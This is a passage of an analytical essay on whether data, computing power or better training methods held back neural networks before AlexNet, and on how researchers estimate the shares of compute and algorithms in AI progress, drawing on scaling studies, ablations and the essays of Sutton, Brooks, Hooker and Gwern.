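An experiment gives better evidence than a list of dates. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the effect of using far more pictures than the ImageNet contest supplied. They used an internal Google collection of 300 million, about 250 times as many. Google's software had labelled the pictures using web pages, links and users' behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained a 101-layer network on the collection and then trained it further on smaller tasks. The last three rows of the table are scores out of 100.

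| Task | Started from ImageNet alone | Started from 300 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet photographs, first guess | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Finding objects, COCO pictures | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Finding objects, PASCAL pictures | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| Outlining objects | 73.6 | 75.3 |

More data helped on every task, even with many wrong labels. Sun and colleagues also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tripling gave a similar gain. But the network went through each sample four times, so the largest run also had thirty times as much training as the smallest. The logarithmic curve therefore shows the combined effect of data and computing power.

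Other results from the experiment show how much the extra pictures depended on computing power. The group had planned about ten passes through the collection but stopped after four, which took two months on 50 graphics cards. These are its scores for finding objects in a held-out part of COCO:

| First trained on | Passes | Pictures processed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 150 | about 160 million | 34.5 |
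| 300 million pictures | 1.3 | about 380 million | 35.0 |
| 300 million pictures | 2.6 | about 770 million | 36.1 |
| 300 million pictures | 4 | about 1.2 billion | 36.8 |

After more than twice as much training, the larger collection had raised the score by only half a point. Most of the gain came later in training, and the score was still rising when the group stopped. The larger collection also helped the larger network more, improving a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network by 3. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of work with such collections, likewise found that the networks' capacity appeared to limit the results.

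More pictures can help a network in ways other than reducing overfitting. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compares training on Google's 300 million pictures with training on a newer collection of nearly 3 billion. The larger collection gave better results even before the network would have finished one pass through the smaller one, when it had hardly seen any picture twice. Greater variety or better labels could explain this.

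### Speech and distorted digits

A lack of data was probably not the main obstacle in every field, since speech recognition had plenty of examples and neural networks still didn't win early there. In 1998 the Berkeley group's largest network learned from 32 million labelled slices of sound, about 27 times the number of photographs used to train AlexNet, yet the group's system came seventh of nine. Speech is easy to label because a program can use a typed transcript to work out when each sound occurs. An hour of speech gave the group about 225,000 labelled slices.

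Neighbouring slices are very similar, so the 32 million examples had less variety than 32 million unrelated ones would, and by the group's own rule its network needed still more examples. But neural networks took over speech recognition only about a decade later. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, notes that the Toronto researchers succeeded with graphics cards in speech before they did with photographs. Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's platform in 2009, and he was surprised by how well it worked. In speech, then, computing power and training methods were more of a limit than the lack of a first large dataset.

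Computing power can also replace some of the missing data. The largest digit network of 2010 trained on more than 60 million different images, although people had labelled only 60,000, because the images were distorted afresh on each of well over a thousand passes. AlexNet used a simpler method. Its program cut squares of 224 by 224 pixels from pictures of 256 by 256, which allows about 32 × 32 positions. It also mirrored half of the squares, so each photograph had 2,048 versions. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that without this, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. Making the copies added almost no training time, because the ordinary processor prepared them while the graphics cards were training.

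Altered copies of training images can substitute for more data only when a programmer knows how to imitate the missing variation. A shifted picture of a cat can teach a network that position does not matter, but not what other breeds look like. Stretching and bending can reproduce most of the variation in handwritten digits, but on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 the error stayed near 20% however large the network was. Cireşan's group won four image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards, but Hsu writes that the datasets were too small for these results to change computer vision.

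### Why the two limits are hard to separate

ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures would have been nearly useless to LeCun's group in 1989, because more examples take longer to process. LeCun's workstation processed about 56,000 digits a day, so one pass through ImageNet would have taken three weeks, even with his tiny network and pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. One pass with a network of AlexNet's size would have taken about 660 years.

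A larger dataset also makes a larger network worthwhile, and under the Berkeley group's rule for speech, computation then grows with the square of the data. A researcher whose machine is a hundred times too slow can use only a tenth of the data, and may not notice that the rest is unavailable. AlexNet was close to the limits of both data and computing power. The contest's photographs were enough to train a network too big for one graphics card, but that network still overfitted badly without dropout. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

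Progress in hardware also produced much of the data. At the resolution AlexNet used, the ImageNet contest's training pictures take up about 240 gigabytes uncompressed, while LeCun's training digits fit into 2 megabytes. ImageNet depended on digital cameras, cheap disks, search engines and tens of thousands of workers with an internet connection. In a broad sense, then, the shortage of data was partly a shortage of hardware. But this does not support the claim that computing power was the bottleneck, because a faster computer in LeCun's laboratory would not have put billions of photographs online.

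Researchers' expectations also linked the two limits, since few people spend years on a dataset that no existing method can use. Deng told Princeton Engineering that using data to build artificial intelligence was "a very bold hypothesis" at the time. Li built her dataset anyway, and finished it about three years before a neural network made good use of it.

For photographs, whether data or computing power was the tighter limit depends on which computer a researcher could use. The graphics cards used to train AlexNet went on sale in 2010, a year after ImageNet appeared, so a student with $1,000 could get the data and the hardware at almost the same time. For anyone who could have used ASCI Red, the computer was available twelve years before the photographs.

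## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

ImageNet, faster graphics cards and several new training methods arrived within a few years of one another, so AlexNet's history alone cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers can instead compare results from many networks to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods. For language models since 2012, most such estimates attribute more of the improvement to compute. But Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of ten. The estimates also cover only the period from 2012, when neural networks' years of failure were already ending.

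### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which represents the quality of the methods and is set to 1 for a chosen starting year. Suppose a later group uses 1,000 times as much compute, and its methods need only a tenth as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute is 10,000 times as large. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to the orders of magnitude each contributes. In this example, compute contributes three of the four, or 75%, and methods contribute one.

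Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute behind the largest AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they measured a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, 80% of that increase came from compute. They thought the factor of 25 was probably too low.

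Their calculation is based on hypothetically enlarging a 2012 system until it matches one from 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They first wanted to ask what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute. That question applies the bottleneck claim to 2012, but they dropped it because nobody can observe the answer. The closest experiment they could think of was an expensive one in which able physicists and mathematicians who knew no modern machine learning would work without access to modern results.

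Some definitions of effective compute include a third factor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies by hardware efficiency, measured in FLOP per dollar, so effective compute grows even for a developer with a fixed budget.

Researchers cannot measure the efficiency factor directly across a large collection of systems, so they usually estimate how much the extra compute should have helped and attribute the remaining improvement to methods, much as economists estimate productivity. The remainder therefore includes better data, more careful tuning and any errors in the compute figures. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster people completed professional tasks with newer AI models and found a gain of about 8.3% a year. It attributed 56% of this gain to compute and the remaining 44% to algorithms, a category that also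 included users getting better at working with AI.

### When the gain depends on scale

The efficiency factor is the compute-equivalent gain of the new methods over the old ones. Most estimates treat it as constant, so that a method that saves four-fifths of the compute in a small training run saves the same fraction in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and define the gain as a function of compute, f. A network trained with the old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute C / f(C). If f rises with C, the new method is a scale-dependent improvement, and "ten times more efficient" means little without the amount of compute it applies to.

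Their own measurements provide an example. They compared the LSTM, the recurrent network from the 1990s, with the transformer. Both types of network read a text and give a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 200. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and Gundlach and colleagues set the floor at 1.9. They trained networks of many sizes and fitted these curves, with C in FLOP:

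LSTM: loss ≈ 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

transformer: loss ≈ 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The exponents look similar, but the difference matters a great deal. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times as much. To find the gain, choose an amount of compute for the transformer, calculate its loss, and solve the LSTM's equation for the compute that gives the same loss:

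| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.37 | 6.2 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 4.16 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 2.86 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Rounding in the published exponents alone could halve or double the final figure.

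When the gain from a new algorithm grows with scale, its share of progress depends on the scale at which we measure it. Suppose the field switches from LSTMs to transformers and also raises its compute from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP. The extra compute contributes six orders of magnitude. The switch contributes 0.8 of an order, or 12% of the total, if we measure it at the starting scale, but 3.1 orders, or 34%, if we measure it at the final scale. Both answers are valid because most of the benefit requires the new method and the extra compute together.

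### Image recognition and language since 2012

Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed instead of fitting curves. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1% with five guesses allowed per image, and counted the operations this took. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2018 version of ShuffleNet needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. The compute required halved about every 16 months. They credited the savings mainly to sparser connections, skip connections, automated searches for good designs, a better match between a network's size and its task, and batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range.

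Measurements like this are sensitive to the details of training. Training programs usually make smaller corrections to the weights as training goes on, and the standard programs reduced the size of these corrections in sudden drops. Reducing it gradually instead often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress in machine translation than in image recognition. The 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 LSTM system, and this three-year reduction was larger than the reduction in image recognition over seven years.

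Erdil and Besiroglu, who later built the training simulator, estimated progress on ImageNet statistically in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They also pointed out that the compute-equivalent gain sometimes has no finite value. An old method may stop improving at some level of performance, however much compute it gets. If a new method passes that level, no amount of compute would let the old one match it.

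The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text and fitted a formula that separated the effects of scale and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, much faster than hardware improved. Even so, they found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms to the overall improvement.

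Gundlach and colleagues quote the resulting total as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, alongside an increase in compute of seven orders of magnitude. On those figures, compute accounts for about 62% of the progress and methods for 38%. The total is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Over eleven years, a 14-month halving time gives a gain of about 700-fold, and a 5-month halving time gives about 90 million-fold.

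The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate statistically, because groups with the most compute often used the newest methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, who found that correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress in methods by a factor of ten.

### Which methods mattered

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. Their totals changed between versions of the paper, and the figures here come from the latest. They began with ablations, putting old components back into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

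| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer function in each unit, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Normalising values before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the corrections | under 1.05 |

Papers that introduced a method generally reported larger gains for it than later comparisons did. The gains from separate components also did not multiply when combined. The group reverted four components at once to imitate the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the reverted one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The parts of a modern network probably work best together, so a single old part does more harm there than it did in its original network.

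The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered much more. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, the gain was 29-fold, and at 2017 compute levels it was about 77-fold. This is consistent with the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found in translation, although the translation systems also differed in other ways.

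Some improvements were too hard to test in such small networks, so the group took estimates for them from other papers. These were a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts", in which only some of a network's parameters work on each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold at small scale, nearly 300 times smaller than the figure the group set out to explain.

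Scale dependence closes most of the gap. The group extended its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a large training budget in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| New balance between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain. The second concerns how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. In 2020 Kaplan and others advised putting most additional compute into more parameters, with the amount of text growing only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that parameters and text should grow at nearly the same rate. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the 2022 advice makes no difference at 10^19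 FLOP, but gives a 1.8-fold gain at 10^21 and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22. The formula also gives gains below 10^19 FLOP, of about 1.5-fold at 10^17 and 2.6-fold at 10^16, so the benefit does not rise steadily with scale.

At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

These results come from very small networks, transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times the compute of the largest transformer run. The group tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. Making that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gave totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Letting the measured losses vary as well widened the range to between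 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the finding about where progress came from is less sensitive to these assumptions than the total is.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers well, while the group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But Droppo and Elibol had already found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, which suggests that the result isn't unique to this experiment.

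Scale dependence also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline used for comparison. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. It stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers.

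### Models since 2022

Newer studies cover the large models behind today's chatbots, where a single test is of little use because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, which share a training recipe within each family but differ in compute, to isolate the effect of compute. They attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better methods and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

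The estimates ranged from 1 to 50, however. Using Llama 2 to estimate the contribution of compute gave a figure of fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold. Capability rose less with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the overall progress was attributed to methods. The group also assumed that gains do not depend on scale, because it lacked the data to check.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached different answers for the best models and for cheaper ones. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used this formula for each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

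log-odds of a right answer = b × log(compute) + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Their training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry raised effective compute 7.5-fold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, so the growth in training compute added about 2.9 and the shared methods about 0.7.

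Methods mattered far more for matching performance that someone else had already achieved. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold. Two models from the same company could also differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute. Image recognition fits the same pattern. AlexNet used a great deal of compute to reach a new level of performance, and later networks matched it with far less.

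The formula does not let a method's value grow with compute. It may therefore attribute to compute some of the frontier gains that came from scale-dependent methods. Compute would still dominate at the frontier after a moderate correction, but the estimate of 80% to 90% may be too high.

Some of the progress these studies credit to algorithms may also have come from better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 (2019) with improvements in collecting and filtering text. On what they call a naive reading of their results, better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that most software progress might come from data quality, and that changing some of the usual assumptions could shift estimates by nearly a factor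 of ten. Gundlach and colleagues allowed only a factor of 3 for data, because an earlier comparison found that most older web datasets were within that factor of one another. If data mattered more than this, the share left for new algorithms is smaller than the headline figures.

### Whether growing compute steered research

The results on scale dependence seem to show that good methods are worth little without large computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another explanation. They begin by contrasting two simple models of progress:

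capability = efficiency × compute

capability = (the smaller of efficiency and compute) × compute

If efficiency and compute are both 100, capability is 10,000 in either model. Raising efficiency to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 in the first model but leaves it unchanged in the second, where better methods have no effect until compute grows too. The second model is a deliberately extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues accept that their evidence rules out the first.

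They add, however, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers would have had little reason to look for methods that helped only on machines a thousand times larger, and could not have confirmed that they worked. They would have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories still do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever their circumstances make valuable.

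If this reply is right, the small gains at small scale reflect what researchers looked for after 2012, and anyone who tried might have found larger ones. The reply also gives some support to the compute-alone claim, which holds that growth in compute would have led to the needed ideas. The argument is plausible, but no measurement supports it yet. Testing it would require comparing fields or periods in which compute grew at different rates.

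The reply also changes what past progress implies for forecasts. If compute stopped growing, progress in methods might slow, or it might shift toward methods for small training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. It adds that scale dependence can support arguments for or against a rapid software-driven acceleration, depending on the rest of the forecaster's model.

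### Applying the estimates to the years before 2012

The few figures that cover years before 2012 come from other kinds of computing. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 study in which Katja Grace compared progress in algorithms and hardware over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Gains from better algorithms were generally 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace regarded these figures as optimistic, partly because people notice and measure problems where progress is fast. The figures still show that slow computers had not stopped programmers in these fields from making large gains through better algorithms.

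The later estimates for neural networks favour the hardware explanation in one respect. If a method helps enormously at 10^21 FLOP but little at 10^15, researchers in the 1990s would have gained little from knowing it. The curves for LSTMs and transformers, when extended to less compute, cross at about 10^13 FLOP, over a hundred times what LeCun's digit reader used. Below that point, the LSTM does better. The fit is unreliable at such a small size or for a different task, but the small transformer that Karpathy tried on the 1989 digits did worse than the original design.

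Gains were sometimes large even at small scale. Karpathy's results with the digit reader suggest that later methods cut the compute it needed perhaps eightfold, at a scale of only about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The total gain from LSTMs to modern transformers at 10^15 FLOP was about the same, at 7.9-fold.

Scale dependence is also a problem for the bottleneck claim. When the advantage of newer methods grows with compute, extra compute is worth less to someone who knows only the old ones. On the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10^21 FLOP does no better than a transformer trained with 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the LSTM wastes more than 99% of its compute. A 1990s researcher given a vastly faster machine might have been in a similar position. Scale dependence is not a problem for the necessity claim, because both curves show that low losses require a great deal of compute.

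The largest omission from these estimates is the techniques that made deep networks trainable. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the ideas behind the LSTM, and their version of it used AdamW and set some of its starting weights with a rule from Glorot and Bengio. The techniques were therefore present on both sides of the comparison. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown believed that their copy of AlexNet started from better-chosen weights than the original.

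Hernandez and Brown also tried to train ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, and it learned nothing. They suspected that carefully chosen starting weights would have solved the problem. If a network cannot learn without a particular idea, more compute may never make up for its absence, so the ratio of compute needed with and without it cannot measure the idea's value.

Even their 44-fold gain includes only progress made after AlexNet, so it leaves out every idea that went into AlexNet itself. They suggested that achieving a capability for the first time, as AlexNet did, might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more, which would be larger than the whole gain they measured over the following seven years.

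## Whether finding new methods itself took computing power

Estimates of progress since 2012 treat compute and methods as separate contributions, but researchers find methods largely by training networks, which also takes compute. If the methods behind AlexNet appeared only once machines were cheap enough for researchers to search for them, then compute alone could have limited early networks, even though those methods mattered a great deal. This explanation works well for methods that help only in large networks, but not for some that a 1989 workstation could have tested in ten days.

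### A search that needed cheap failures

Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, asks why almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated neural networks. His answer has five steps:

1. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers years earlier, and those results would have justified more spending.
2. They could find the right techniques only by running many prototypes that failed, and nobody would pay for a long series of failures on a supercomputer.
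3. On a small machine with little data, a programmer can always do better by building in knowledge of the problem. General methods such as neural networks therefore lose the early comparisons, often to methods that gain much less from larger machines.
4. After years of losing, neural networks attracted little research. The cost of a convincing demonstration kept falling, but nobody took forecasts from a field with that record seriously.
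5. Eventually a single graphics card was enough to try many designs and set a record, and the record convinced people.

Figures for Sandia's ASCI Red make it plausible that finding new methods itself took computing power. At 10% of the machine's peak speed, one AlexNet run would have taken 30 days, so a hundred runs would have occupied the $55 million machine for its entire eight-year life. Twenty pairs of gaming graphics cards, costing about $20,000, could complete a hundred six-day runs in a month.

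However, not every attempt has to be full size. The Toronto group tried out rectified units on a small network, and Bell Labs predicted the result of a three-week run from much shorter ones. Failed attempts therefore took less computing power than this calculation suggests, at least when a method already helps at small scale.

Gwern's argument differs from the bottleneck claim. He thinks capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s if researchers had known what they were doing from the start. On this view, computers could have run useful networks long before 2012, but they were too expensive for researchers to do the searching needed to find those networks.

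Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, gave a simpler account in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one. "So the bottleneck was compute," he concluded. In his account, researchers needed compute to prove that their existing ideas worked.

### Good ideas that nobody took up

A lack of proof would explain why good ideas went unused. Rectified units, max-pooling and an early form of dropout each took twenty years or more to become widely adopted. Gwern gives the example of the residual network, which is built around skip connections. He dates it to the 1980s, earlier than Schmidhuber does, and says it had no effect until researchers reinvented it in 2015.

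Early networks had few layers, which could explain this delay. With hyperbolic tangent units and the usual starting weights, about 19% of the error signal remains after three layers, which was enough for LeCun's digit reader, but only 0.4% remains after ten. Skip connections solve this problem, but hardly anyone had it before they had enough computing power to train deep networks, so a fair trial in 1989 might well have shown no benefit.

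Other delays are harder to attribute to slow computers. LeCun's workstation could have tested shifted training images and dropout, which were probably the main improvements in Karpathy's retrained digit reader. Anyone who knew how variances add could have derived the rule for scaling the starting weights on paper in 1986, without running an experiment.

Gwern could answer that few people were looking for such methods because neural networks had such a poor record, which is part of the trap. That may be true, but it makes his argument hard to test, because any delay then counts as support for it. The $151,000 cluster of PCs from 2000 offers a partial test. Its owners could have repeated their 57-hour run about 150 times in a year, enough for a long series of failures, yet they reported only one run. Either computing still had to become much cheaper before people could escape the trap, or something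 other than price was holding them back.

### General methods and built-in knowledge

Gwern calls his third step the flip side of an argument by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that throughout the history of AI, general methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, which would make adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly longer than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. The built-in knowledge then limits further progress, and simpler programs based on search or learning overtake the ones that rely on it.

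His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features by hand, and neural networks later learned their own detectors.

These examples give little help in predicting when a general method will win, or which one will. The best speech systems of 1998 were themselves statistical, and they beat the Berkeley group's neural network by a wide margin. In chess, Deep Blue won with brute force in 1997, but the experiment with a slowed-down modern program showed that an ordinary PC would have been enough with better software. Sutton also writes that speech recognition improved when computation became available "and a means was found to put it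 to good use", which implies that someone had to find a method as well.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that convolutional networks, one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, have human knowledge in their design. People built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks said a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

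The plain digit networks of 2010 bear on this objection because they narrowly beat the best convolutional result without using convolution. Training the largest one took about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, nearly 100,000 times as much as LeCun's digit reader needed, although it learned from a larger collection and reached a much lower error rate. It also depended on a program that shifted and bent the digits in ways people had chosen. Brooks argues more generally that people who create huge labelled datasets are still supplying knowledge, only in a different place. He adds that most problems also require people to design a suitable network and training procedure.

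Brooks concludes that we should count everything a solution uses, including human ingenuity, money and electricity. He was right that training would become too expensive for universities. He also warned that Moore's law was slowing, but the slowdown did not stop the growth in compute. Computing speed per dollar has recently risen by only about 30% a year, while the compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year because companies spent more. The falling cost of computation that Sutton describes therefore explains only a small part of recent growth.

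Sutton and Brooks disagree less about AlexNet than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton objects to building in what people know about the world, but he accepts convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern networks keep. Dropout, rectified units and better starting weights are ways of learning, so Sutton can accept them as general methods and Brooks can count them as human ingenuity. *The Bitter Lesson* therefore does not support the part of the compute-alone claim that treats the necessary ideas as minor.

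### Ideas that suit the machine

Sutton writes about the amount of computation, but the kind of machine matters too. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. An ordinary processor exchanges data with memory through a narrow channel, so it is poorly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers.

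Designing a different chip was a bad investment while Moore's law held. Hooker estimates that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and by then ordinary processors would have caught up with much of its advantage. She calls it a fluke that a parallel chip funded by the video game market also suited neural networks. Good software for neural networks was also missing until the 2000s. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules.

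Hooker overstates parts of this history. She writes that it wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, but LeCun's group trained one with three hidden layers on a workstation in 1989. She also lists the Ring Array Processor among machines designed for logic programming, but the Berkeley speech group built it to train neural networks and used it for that. Specialised hardware for neural networks therefore existed, but it did not make them prevail over other methods.

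If graphics cards were 35 times as fast as ordinary processors by 2012, that speedup equaled about five doublings, or ten years of Moore's law. Without graphics cards, a student with $1,000 might have had to wait until about 2022 to train AlexNet in a week. A company could have done it much sooner by buying more processors, as Google did for its 2012 network.

Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, applies the idea to today's networks in Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an interview from 2025. "It feels like the algorithms are following the hardware," he said. Arithmetic has become very cheap, while moving data is expensive by comparison, and he thinks deep learning took off roughly for that reason. Multiplying two tables of n by n numbers shows why. It takes about 2n³ operations, but the machine only has to read two tables and write one:

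operations per number moved ≈ 2n³ / 3n² = 2n / 3

When a machine multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, it does 667 operations for each number it moves. Multiplying one of those tables by a single column takes only about two operations per number moved, so a fast chip would spend most of its time waiting for data. Training on one example at a time has the same problem, because the machine uses each weight only briefly after fetching it, while training on a batch uses each weight many times per fetch.

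Patel asked what AI would look like if memory had become cheap instead of arithmetic. Jeff Dean replied that it would rely more on lookups in very large memories. He had built such a system in 2007, a language model that counted how often every five-word sequence occurred in two trillion words of text. Google's translation team had an earlier version that took twelve hours to translate a sentence because it read from disk 100,000 times for each word. Dean spread the counts over the memory of 200 machines and cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

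The comparison of LSTMs with transformers also depends on how well each suits the hardware. An LSTM must process a text one token at a time, while a transformer can train on a whole passage at once, which gives a graphics card larger tables to multiply. Compute-equivalent gain is based on the number of operations, not how fast a machine can do them, so it leaves out this part of the transformer's advantage.

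It is harder to show that hardware is holding back a better idea today. Hooker suggests the capsule network as an example. In principle, it handles rotated objects better than a convolutional network, but it is difficult to train on specialised chips. She admits that nobody can easily tell whether such an idea would succeed on different hardware.

Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, likewise gives most of the credit for AlexNet to people outside the field, such as the engineers who made chips faster, enlarged hard disks, and built image search and Mechanical Turk. He calls the network itself the "final assembly", and found it hard to name any single thing that could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier.

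### How much compute a new method takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how much compute researchers used to develop 36 newer methods. All are used in one or both of two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the compute for every network trained for the original paper. The table gives some of his figures. The last column shows how long AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed for the same computation at their average speed of 10^12 FLOP/s.

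| Method | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Time on AlexNet's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into tokens | 2016 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 3 months |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 15 months |
| AdamW | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping values in range | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 4 years |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data to and from memory | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 20 years |

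About half of the 36 methods would still have been possible if every research project had been limited to the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. A quarter of the methods needed almost no training runs, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and give the same results. Some of these still required a large machine. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a way of spreading a network over many chips, on hardware with a peak speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

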